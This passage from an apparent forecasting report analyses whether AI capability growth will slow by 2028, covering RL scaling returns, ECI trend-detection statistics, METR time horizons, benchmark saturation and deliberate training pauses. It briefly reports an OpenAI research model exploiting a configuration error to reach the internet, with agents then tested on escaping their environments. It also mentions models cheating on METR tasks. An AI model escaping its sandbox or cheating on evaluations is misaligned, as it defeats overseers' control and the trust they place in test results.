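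The most useful later evidence is in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), which reports both results from one set of experiments. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model (Google's open family) on 48,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@*k* up to 1,024 attempts. On mathematics, the most common result matched that of Yue and colleagues, with scores improving at one attempt and falling at 1,024. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Small changes in the training data could reverse the result. On a programming benchmark, Qwen's pass@1024 moved in one direction after training on mathematics alone and in the other when 5,000 programming problems were added.

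Cheng and colleagues explain this with a two-stage model, in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked in training more common, and this preference carries over to similar problems. If one of the favoured strategies works on a new problem, the success rate rises. If none does, the model can stop solving a problem it used to solve occasionally. Pass@*k* can therefore go up or down without the model learning any new strategy.

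Even a rise in pass@*k* doesn't prove that RL has given a model a new ability. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Pass@256 rises from under 3 percent to 92 percent, which looks like a new ability, although the base model could always have solved the problem with enough attempts.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies directly, using 16 answers per model to each of 240 questions. After RL, the Qwen model used fewer different strategies per question (an average of 2.66, down from 3.24), but 12.7 percent of its answers followed a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers. Some of those strategies were probably not new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of being absent from 16 answers.

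For forecasting, whether RL creates an ability or brings it out matters less than it seems. A user can't usually pick the one correct answer out of 10,000, so an ability that RL makes reliable is new in practice. The more important question is how much ability is left to bring out. Yue and colleagues found that across six RL methods, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. So even if the base model sets a limit, those models were far below it. Nesov would answer that for many important tasks the base model isn't reliable even with 400 attempts, so the limit would still be far too low.

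Better pretraining would raise the limit. This links weak returns from RL to a compute slowdown, because developers who can't afford larger base models would also have less to gain from RL.

### Curves that flatten

If RL does have a limit, it should appear as a curve that flattens as compute grows. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips studying such curves. They measured the share of held-out problems that a model solved as training went on, and fitted

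$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R$ is the share solved after $C$ units of RL compute, and $R_0$ is the share solved at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ is how steeply the curve rises.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched its results up to 100,000, and one fitted to the first 16,000 hours of a bigger model's run stayed accurate up to 45,000. This makes RLVR more predictable than Nesov could have known when he wrote in spring 2025.

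Ceilings also varied with the method. In one comparison, running the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers also raised it but slowed early progress. Most other changes only affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. After the researchers combined the best methods into one recipe, undoing any single choice hardly changed the ceiling, so improving a good recipe may help less than improving a poor one.

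Unfortunately, a curve with a ceiling and one without can look almost the same for a long time. The table takes a ceiling curve with $B = 1$ and draws a straight line (on a logarithmic scale of compute) through its middle section:

| Compute, as a multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Gain so far on the ceiling curve | Gain so far on the straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
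| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% |
| 8 | 89% | 100% |
| 16 | 94% | 117% |

Someone who fits both curves up to twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and then doubles the compute will see a difference of 3 percent of the total gain. If RL can add 30 percentage points in all, that is a difference of one point, well within the noise. Only at four times the fitted range does the gap become obvious. (With a higher $B$, the curve flattens sooner and the difference is easier to detect.)

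Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted both kinds of curve to 200 training steps and then continued training to 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both curves fitted those 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming flattened. Predictions were good for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. They also mention that Meta reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model in April 2026, but those gains were in scores on the training tasks, which are the easiest to improve.

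The choice of score matters as well. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained much smaller systems to play two video games. The average game score didn't extrapolate well from small runs to large ones, but a rating based on which of two systems did better on the same level predicted results for runs with up to 100 times as much compute. The researchers doubt that every RL task has a scaling law. Language models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to distrust a stall that appears in only one score.

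A bigger weakness of the public evidence is its small scale. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 GB200-hours come to about 4 × 10²³ operations. If only a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute went to RL, OpenAI used over 200 times as much. Developers may have seen their curves flatten or continue at scales far beyond what outsiders can check.

### Ord's estimate

Toby Ord tried to estimate the returns at that scale from charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, but the spacing still showed how many powers of ten each chart covered. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that slope, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The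 o3 chart showed a roughly similar slope, rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

So RL needed twice as many powers of ten as inference for the same gain. To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, is worth a 1,000-fold increase in inference. That is three powers of ten, and twice three is six:

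100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000,000× RL

Ord estimated that developers had increased RL compute about a million-fold by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. If RL now makes up half of that cost, another million-fold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000, which no developer can afford. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before RL scaling stopped being cheap.

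Gains from compute should slow when the catch-up ends. On Ord's scale, each power of ten in RL compute is worth a third of a power of ten in pretraining. A year of tenfold increases every four months multiplies RL compute by 1,000, which is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining. After the catch-up, a year of 5× growth in RL is worth only a 1.7× increase in pretraining. If pretraining grew 5× a year throughout, the combined gain from compute would fall by about 45 percent, even though total compute was still on trend.

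The million-fold figure is fragile because Ord multiplied two uncertain ratios in the exponent. If RL needed 1.5 times as many powers of ten as inference instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 30,000-fold. The ratio between training and inference may also not carry over to language models, because one of its two sources is a study of a system that plays board games.

Critics also pointed out that the public charts mix several causes. OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on different base models, and some of the gain that Ord attributed to RL may have come from better pretraining, in which case RL was even less efficient than he thought. Others argued that inference, besides being a running cost, can also improve the next model. A developer can let a model reason for a long time, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them so that it reaches the same answers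 in less time.

Another objection was that companies have strong incentives to find better methods. Khatri and colleagues' results partly support this, since training recipes differed widely in how fast performance improved and where it levelled off. But incentives don't show that a better method exists, and forecasters can't predict when someone will discover one.

A rough test of Ord's view is whether capability growth slowed in 2026. It should have if developers were close to the end of the catch-up in October 2025, unless something else compensated. Epoch AI's November 2026 update still had the best ECI scores rising 14 points a year. That is a single rate for the whole period since September 2024, so it could hide a recent slowdown, and better methods or larger pretraining runs may have compensated. Still, the figure doesn't support the idea that progress stopped suddenly when cheap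 RL scaling ended.

### Four signs of weak returns

| Sign | Who could see it first | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better methods no longer raise the fitted ceiling | Developers | Halfway through an RL run |
| Gains appear only on tasks that a program can check | Developers, then anyone with access to the model | Within weeks of release |
| Pass@1 rises but pass@*k* at high *k* doesn't | Developers, or anyone for open models | During training, or within weeks of an open release |
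| Spending on training environments falls | Developers and their suppliers | Before the affected runs start |

Ceilings are the most direct evidence of weak returns. Khatri and colleagues found that the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three identical runs, so a difference between two recipes means little unless it is at least roughly 0.03. Several years of new methods that all approached the same ceiling would be a bad sign, but one stalled recipe would not. Outside researchers can look for this pattern with open models. At $7 an hour, close to recent rents for a B300, a run of 100,000 GPU-hours costs about $700,000, which is expensive for a university but affordable for a government institute. The test problems need to be hard and have correct answer keys, because errors in the keys put the ceiling below 100 percent for any model.

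Whether gains spread to other tasks may be the most important sign, because most work has no answer key. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics always improved mathematics, but its effect elsewhere depended on the model. Trained on the same problems, Qwen and Gemma moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Khatri and colleagues found that in runs with small batches, scores on held-out training problems kept improving after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. A developer tracking only the held-out problems would have missed the stall.

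Outsiders could make a similar mistake with METR's time horizon. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where a program can often check the result, so the horizon could keep doubling while progress stalled in work such as legal advice or management. To notice this, a forecaster would need tests that human experts grade and that are run the same way on each new model. A difference in progress between the two kinds of test would not prove that RL was the cause, because successive models also differ in size, data and pretraining.

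A gap between pass@1 and pass@*k* is a weak sign of a slowdown on its own. Yue and colleagues first reported it in April 2025, and AI progress has shown no obvious slowdown since. It would be a stronger sign if pass@1 came close to the base model's pass@256, because RL would then have used up most of what the base model offered. Developers can measure this at any time, but outsiders usually can't for frontier models because the companies don't release the base versions. Outsiders can still compare one release with the next, and doing so isn't very expensive. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, 1,024 answers of 10,000 tokens each to 30 competition problems cost about $15,000.

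A fall in spending on training environments would be the earliest warning. An environment is a set of tasks and the software that runs and checks them. Because a model learns nothing from problems it always solves, a developer that still gets good returns from RL has to keep buying or building harder ones. Developers who lost confidence in RL would probably cut these purchases before their next large run, months before any affected model came out. Outsiders would have to rely on suppliers' revenue or press reports, which would arrive a quarter or more later. Purchases could also fall while returns stayed good, if developers built more environments themselves or had their models write the tasks.

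### Will the question be settled by 2028?

*Slowdown After 2028* predicted the uncertainty about RLVR "should mostly resolve" by 2028. In the spring of 2025, Nesov saw no public evidence that RLVR was useful beyond a modest amount of training, or that it generalised far beyond competition mathematics and programming. He thought the answer would come either with time or from a paper on scaling laws.

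About half a year later, the paper by Khatri and colleagues answered much of the first part. RLVR can use at least 100,000 GPU-hours productively, and its results within one kind of task are fairly predictable. The evidence on generalisation is more recent and much less clear.

Developers will probably know by 2028 whether returns from RL follow a ceiling curve or a straight line. Suppose RL reached half of their training compute at the start of 2026 and stayed there. By January 2028, RL compute would have grown another 25-fold if total compute grew 5× a year, and about 6-fold if it grew 2.5× a year. Both exceed the fourfold increase needed to tell the two curves apart in the example above, so developers would be able to tell even if compute growth slowed to the lower rate.

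Outsiders will probably be able to tell whether returns from reinforcement learning (RL) are weak in mathematics and programming, where they can run cheap tests on open models. They may still be unsure in 2028 about work that no program can check, because they would have to separate the effect of RL from everything else that changed between two models. Only the developers can isolate that effect at full scale, and a company with disappointing results would have little reason to publish them.

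## How long would it take to see a slowdown in capability scores?

Outsiders can test what a model does even when they can't see how a company trained it. If progress slowed for any reason, the best ECI scores would eventually rise by less than 14 points a year. But the scores are noisy and a new record comes only about every seven weeks, so it takes a while to tell a slower trend from a few weak releases.

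### The record scores since September 2024

The ECI is calculated from benchmark scores alone, without release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume a particular trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the models overlap on enough benchmarks to put them on one scale. Since November 4, 2026, Epoch AI has used a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent.

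The table uses Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, before the change of method. It lists every reasoning model that set a record on release. The last column gives each score's distance from a straight line fitted to all 13 scores.

| Released | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Distance from trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sept 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | −0.7 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | +1.6 |
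| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | −0.4 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | +1.4 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | −0.3 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed | −0.1 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | −2.2 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | −1.0 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | +0.1 |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | −0.9 |
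| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | +0.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | +1.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | +0.5 |

No model beat Fable 5 in the twelve weeks that followed, and by September 1 it was 2.7 points below the trend line, which had reached 165.2. This gap was only weak evidence of a slowdown. Two earlier gaps between records had been longer, and if records arrived at random at their usual rate, about one gap in five would last twelve weeks or more. By mid-November two newer models had taken the lead, and Epoch AI still put growth at 14 points a year.

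### How long the 2024 acceleration took to confirm

The ECI trend has already changed once, upwards, by about as much as a forecaster would want to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. Of 5,000 candidate dates for the break, April 8, 2024 fitted best. Growth nearly doubled, from 8.3 points a year before that date to 15.5 after it. Epoch AI published the result on December 23, 2025, more than 20 months after the break.

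Even then the evidence was only moderate. The data were 5.7 times as likely under two trend lines as under one (the Bayes factor). That should have raised a 50 percent belief in a break to 85 percent, and a 20 percent belief to 59 percent. The 90 percent interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

Some of the delay came from waiting for the index rather than from statistics. The paper behind the index appeared in December 2025, so nobody could have run this test in 2024. A forecaster who looks for a slowdown in 2027 will already have the index.

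In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted later scores, mainly over the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. This moves the break to September 2024, just outside the first analysis's interval.

The two dates conflict less than they seem to. In the September 2026 fit, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. The first method doesn't allow jumps, so its line has to bend upwards early to reach the higher level. Extended backwards, the two lines in the September fit cross in February 2024, so the first method would find a break in early 2024 even if nothing had changed until September. A slowdown caused by compute probably wouldn't begin with a jump, so its date might be easier to agree on.

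Not everyone accepts that reasoning models caused the break. According to the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, METR's time horizon also seems to start growing faster around February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration may be a measurement artefact shared by both series, arguing that the size of an ECI point, like that of an IQ point, depends on modelling assumptions. The same doubt would apply to any slowdown in the index.

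### The detection arithmetic

How long would it take to confirm a slowdown with the index already running? Suppose that *r* models set a record each year, that a typical record lies *s* points from the trend line, and that *T* years have passed since growth changed. A line fitted to the new records has a slope with a standard error of about

$$s\sqrt{\frac{12}{r\,T^3}}$$

The $T^3$ appears because waiting both adds records and spreads them over a longer period, which makes the slope much easier to measure.

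A common standard is to accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and to want an 80 percent chance of catching a real change. To meet it, the change in slope has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the misses). If growth falls by Δ points a year, the wait in years is therefore

$$T = \left(\frac{12}{r}\right)^{1/3}\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\Delta}\right)^{2/3}$$

The lead changed 17 times in the 28 months to June 2026, so *r*, the number of lead changes per year, is about 7.3. With an assumed scatter of 1.5 points, a slowdown from 14 to 7 points a year would take 1.18 × 0.71 ≈ 0.84 years, or about 10 months, to see.

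The published series has a smaller scatter, about 1.15 points. The squared distances in the table of records add up to 14.7, and dividing by 11 (13 records minus 2, for the two numbers that define the line) and taking the square root gives this figure.

| ECI growth falls from 14 points a year to | Wait with *s* = 1.5 | Wait with *s* = 1.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 10 months | 8 months |
| 8 | 11 months | 9 months |
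| 10 | 15 months | 12 months |
| 11 | 18 months | 15 months |

The middle rows matter most here, because 8 and 10 points a year are the earlier rough estimates for a compute slowdown alone.

Halving the wait would take eight times as many records, because the wait is inversely proportional to the cube root of *r*.

### Which assumptions matter

These waits are mostly too short, because the formula assumes that the forecaster knows the old slope exactly and knows when the break happened, and that records are independent and keep arriving at the same rate. But the formula also fits the new line from scratch, ignoring where the old one ended, which makes the waits longer than they should be. The next table starts from a scatter of 1.15 and changes one assumption at a time.

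| Assumption | Fall from 14 to 7 | Fall from 14 to 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the formula | 8 months | 15 months |
| Old slope estimated from the 13 records | 9 months | 17 months |
| Records become rarer as growth slows | 11 months | 16 months |
| Half of each record's deviation carries over to the next | 12 months | 21 months |
| Unknown break date, so the threshold rises from 2.8 to 3.8 standard errors | 10 months | 18 months |
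| New line has to start where the old one ended | 5 months | 9 months |

The most doubtful assumption is that the distances are independent. Successive records can come from the same company and even the same base model, as with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and they share most of their benchmarks. The 13 distances show almost no correlation between one record and the next, but a true correlation of 0.5 could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

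The last four adjustments partly cancel out, leaving a wait of about 12 months for a fall to 7 and 18 months for a fall to 11, close to the initial estimates. For the falls to 8 and 10 that a compute slowdown might cause, the wait is about 13 to 15 months. The wait starts when capability growth slows, which may be well after compute growth does.

Ho and colleagues report much faster detection for speed-ups. In their simulations, the method reliably detected a doubling of growth within two to three months. A slowdown would take longer to detect because the change in slope is smaller and records become rarer. Doubling growth from 14 points a year changes the slope by 14, while halving it changes the slope by only 7. Records also come more often when progress speeds up. If the two lines have to meet and the number of records rises and falls with growth, the formula gives just under three months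 for a doubling and almost seven for a halving.

The simulations also had a single sharp break, and Ho and colleagues warn that real accelerations may be more gradual. A compute slowdown would probably be gradual too, because algorithmic progress could take years to adjust to having fewer new chips. The decline would be small at first, when it would be hardest to detect.

A forecaster who can't wait a year could watch for one unusually weak record. Epoch AI's September data include a 90 percent prediction interval for the next record. For the end of 2026, the interval runs from 166.2 to 176.3, around a trend value of 169.9. If growth had halved in June 2026, a typical record would fall to the bottom of the interval after about six months. But even with no slowdown, one record in twenty should fall below the interval. With seven records a year, that gives about a 30 percent chance of at least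 one false alarm each year.

### Why METR's time horizon can't settle it

METR's measure is easier to interpret than the ECI because it is in hours of human work rather than points. It could also be used to test a specific prediction. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Growth was about 3× a year before 2024. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a return from 10× to 3× a year would correspond to a fall from about 17 ECI points a year to 8.

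METR's tasks are now too easy to show whether capability scores are slowing down. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated. Few of its tasks would take a person more than 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4.8 hours. If the horizon has doubled every four months since then, the best models passed 16 hours around June 2026. Above that level the result depends on a handful of tasks, and a model that succeeds at nearly all of them could have a time horizon of 20 hours or 200 hours.

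The uncertainty was already large below the limit. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 20 hours, a range of 3.5 doublings, or about 14 months of progress at the same pace. The same model's ECI interval, from 148.0 to 152.7, covers about four months. (METR's intervals are 95 percent and Epoch AI's are 90 percent, which explains only a little of the difference. Errors that affect all models alike also matter less for a trend than for a single value.)

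Analysis choices affect the results more as fewer tasks remain that are hard enough to test new models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' 50 percent time horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier models' horizons less. A 20 percent drop equals about a third of a doubling, or more than a month of progress. One model has three published time horizons, depending on how the scoring treats attempts in which it cheated.

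A new suite of much longer tasks would fix most of this, but in August 2026 METR still listed Time Horizon 1.1 as the current version. METR also measures some models late and skips others, so even a better suite might produce fewer data points a year than the ECI.

### When benchmarks run out

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. By then, the best models score so close to the maximum that further progress barely shows. The ECI addresses this by combining old benchmarks with new ones, but it still needs some that are difficult for today's best models.

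How long a benchmark stays useful depends on its slope. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty in the index, 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML one of 0.08. The ECI formula gives these expected scores:

| Model's ECI | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 24% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 96% | 76% |
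| 170 | 99% | 88% |

ARC-AGI separates models with capability scores of 140 and 150 very well but barely separates models at 160 and 170, which WeirdML still separates. WeirdML is worse than ARC-AGI at separating models at 140 and 150, so ordinary noise in its scores is more likely to obscure the difference between them.

Mistakes in an answer key make saturation worse. If 3 percent of a benchmark's answers were wrong, even a perfect model would score 97 percent. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, a score of 97 percent corresponds to an ECI of about 162. Judged on that benchmark alone, every better model would also appear to have an ECI of 162, so continued progress would be indistinguishable from a halt.

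New benchmarks have the opposite problem. At first nearly every model scores close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their estimated difficulty somewhat too high. Epoch AI revises the estimates as more scores arrive, which also changes the scores of old models. In the December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. Fable 5 had a score of 161 when it took the lead in June, according to the news site ProPakistani, and its score had risen 1.5 points by September. These changes are as large as the normal scatter around the trend, so a forecaster should only compare scores from the same edition of the index.

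Because the index gives each model a single score, its growth could also slow without any slowdown in overall progress if companies shifted effort towards skills it covers poorly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and that several did worse than predicted on one that tests image understanding. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes giving each model separate scores for four abilities. This could show which kind of progress had slowed, but each trend would rest on fewer benchmarks and so take longer to measure.

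### A measure for 2027 and 2028

At 14 points a year, the best models would reach an ECI of about 198 by the end of 2028. If growth halved at the start of 2027, they would reach about 184. Models at either level would score over 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI as it stands in the index. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 190, the slowdown would be easy to see, because the expected score would be 22 percent instead of 84 percent.

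At the current pace, the best scores on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope rise from 10 to 90 percent in about 18 months. Since the ECI requires four scores in that range, benchmark developers would have to produce about three new benchmarks a year just to keep the best models in the index. Detecting a slowdown reliably would take more, because an estimate from four benchmarks is noisy. The new benchmarks should also include some tasks that current models can already do, so that analysts can estimate a benchmark's difficulty before frontier models can do its harder tasks.

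METR's approach would require extremely long tasks. Ho and colleagues' simple extrapolation puts the time horizon in October 2028 at 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Timing several people on dozens of projects that each last a few months would be slow and expensive, and newer models might be out before the results arrived.

Some harder tests already exist. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, and found that they struggled to do so. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models, including the top two on the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on its own work tasks. Tests like these are especially valuable because the measures that sped up in 2024 mostly cover programming and mathematics.

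A new benchmark needs scores for earlier models before it can show a slowdown. Evaluators can get those scores by running the older models under the same conditions, with the same tools and the same limit on reasoning, but they have to do this while companies still offer the models. A benchmark that first appears in 2028 could measure growth from then on, but without scores for the models of 2026 it couldn't show that growth used to be faster.

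## What can be mistaken for a slowdown, and what can hide one?

Even a perfect benchmark would show only that progress had slowed, not why. Scores can stall while compute grows on trend, and they can keep rising after compute growth has slowed. People have announced the end of scaling several times, so a forecaster needs to know whether they were right.

### Four early alarms

In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that a slowdown in compute growth "may have already begun". One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that made deep learning popular in 2012. CSET was almost certain that developers couldn't keep up this rate of growth, because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused data congestion between processors.

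A 600,000-fold increase in eight years is about 5.3× a year. Growth since 2020 has been about 5× a year, so CSET's forecast of a slowdown was wrong. The obstacles were real, but companies paid to overcome them. CSET's view of the past held up better, since Epoch AI later found that growth had slowed around 2018.

Before GPT-5 came out, another forecaster gave a 33 percent chance that the number of chips in the largest training runs would grow much more slowly right after it. The forecaster reasoned that GPT-5 might need 250,000 chips and 250 megawatts of electricity, when the largest data centers used about 150 megawatts. Ten times as many chips would need 2.5 gigawatts, and if that capacity took four years to build, the number of chips could grow only 1.8× a year. Readers objected that Google had already trained its Gemini model across several data centers, and the forecaster added a note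 that the claim was probably wrong.

The forecast may have been less wrong than the note suggests. GPT-5 turned out smaller than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra used somewhat more than 100,000 chips, so the expected power shortage could not have stopped OpenAI. But GPT-4.5 had already used 40,000 to 100,000 chips, so the number of chips in OpenAI's largest runs has grown slowly.

The best-known alarm came in November 2024. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to start a rival company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI employees saw a much smaller improvement in Orion, the model later released as GPT-4.5, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They blamed a shortage of good text, and synthetic data that made the new model resemble older ones. (Sutskever's new company had much less money than its competitors, so it stood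 to gain if investors lost faith in scale.)

AI progress was already speeding up when these reports appeared, so it was a mistake to read them as a forecast of slower progress. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months earlier, and the best ECI scores were rising nearly twice as fast as before. The narrower claim about pretraining has proved more accurate, since OpenAI's next flagship model was smaller.

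Toby Ord wrote in October 2025 that pretraining scaling had stalled. He later added that, nearly three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice as much compute, and that yearly growth in frontier training compute had fallen from more than 10× to less than 3×. He did not claim that the scaling laws had failed, and he accepted that the slump might be temporary. Astra ended the stall, but OpenAI's growth of about 3× a year since GPT-4 is still close to Ord's lower rate. Training compute at the rest of the frontier may have grown faster.

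Two of the four forecasts failed, and the two about the size of training runs remain open. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough success rate for small samples by adding one success and one failure to the record. The rate is (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 17 percent, if both open forecasts fail, and 50 percent if both succeed. Even if both fail, the 90 percent interval runs from 1 to 45 percent.

The sample is also poor, because people remember bold claims that failed more easily than cautious ones that came true, and all four cases concern a single trend. The list omits the best-documented break, around 2018, because nobody raised an alarm at the time. The trend also gets harder to continue each year as the largest runs take up more of the world's chips, so failed alarms from 2022 are weak evidence about 2028. The record justifies some suspicion of the next announcement, but not much more.

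### Pauses by choice

In 2026 developers began to pause training for reasons unrelated to chips. That September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. OpenAI didn't announce this until October 23, so outsiders would have counted training as paused for three weeks after it had resumed.

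Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model for longer, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that the decision wasn't prompted by a safety incident or a credible concern about one. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

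Although six weeks is a long time in the AI industry, a delay of that length has only a small effect on the data. If training compute grows 5× a year, a run that starts six weeks late is about 17 percent smaller than the trend for its date. On the ECI, six weeks of progress amounts to 1.6 points, only a little more than the ordinary scatter of records around the trend. A company that then resumes its old pace stays six weeks behind, but its growth rate returns to normal.

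A rule that applies to every new model could have a larger effect. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026).

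The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, roughly six weeks apart. If each model depended entirely on help from the one before, these waits would lengthen that cycle. A 14-day wait would stretch it from six weeks to eight and cut the pace by a quarter. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch it to 15 to 19 weeks and cut the pace by about 60 to 70 percent. These are upper limits, because work on successive models overlaps and researchers can keep using the older model while they wait.

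OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further on the day of Amodei's announcement and proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. If governments enforced such limits, progress would slow for as long as the law lasted. Developers would also have less reason to buy chips, so the deliberate slowdown in progress could slow compute growth too.

### Models kept inside the company

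Public scores can stall while training continues. UNN reports that Anthropic recently suspended public releases of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at the Mythos model and otherwise unchanged progress. Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

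Longer waits between training and release can look like slower progress. Suppose a company usually releases models three months after training them, but over one year the wait grows to nine months. The public then sees only six months of progress that year. If ECI scores normally rise 14 points a year, public scores would rise only 7, the same as if real growth had halved. Once the wait stopped growing, public scores would rise at the old rate again but remain six months behind the earlier trend.

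These cases differ in what happens outside the score charts.

| What to check | Compute slowdown | Deliberate pause | Withheld models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip orders and construction starts | Growth falls, usually first | Little change | Little change |
| Public scores | Rise more slowly for years | Rise late once, then at the old rate | Rise more slowly while waits lengthen |
| Unreleased models | Improve more slowly | Arrive late | Improve on trend |
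| Company announcements | Often none | Usually a reason and a rough end date | Sometimes |

Chip orders are probably the most useful check on whether a pause in pretraining is part of a wider slowdown. A company that stops pretraining for six weeks has no reason to cancel a building due in 2028, and it can use its idle chips for experiments or customers. If orders fall as well, the pause may be hiding a shortage of money or confidence. A company could also present an unavoidable delay as caution, though this is less likely if it moves more than 100 people to other work.

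Analysts can remove known pauses from the data before fitting a trend. A year with a six-week pause has 46 working weeks, so if the pause affected the whole frontier, on-trend growth would be 12.4 ECI points instead of 14. The pause alone would not explain growth of only 8 points.

### Longer answers

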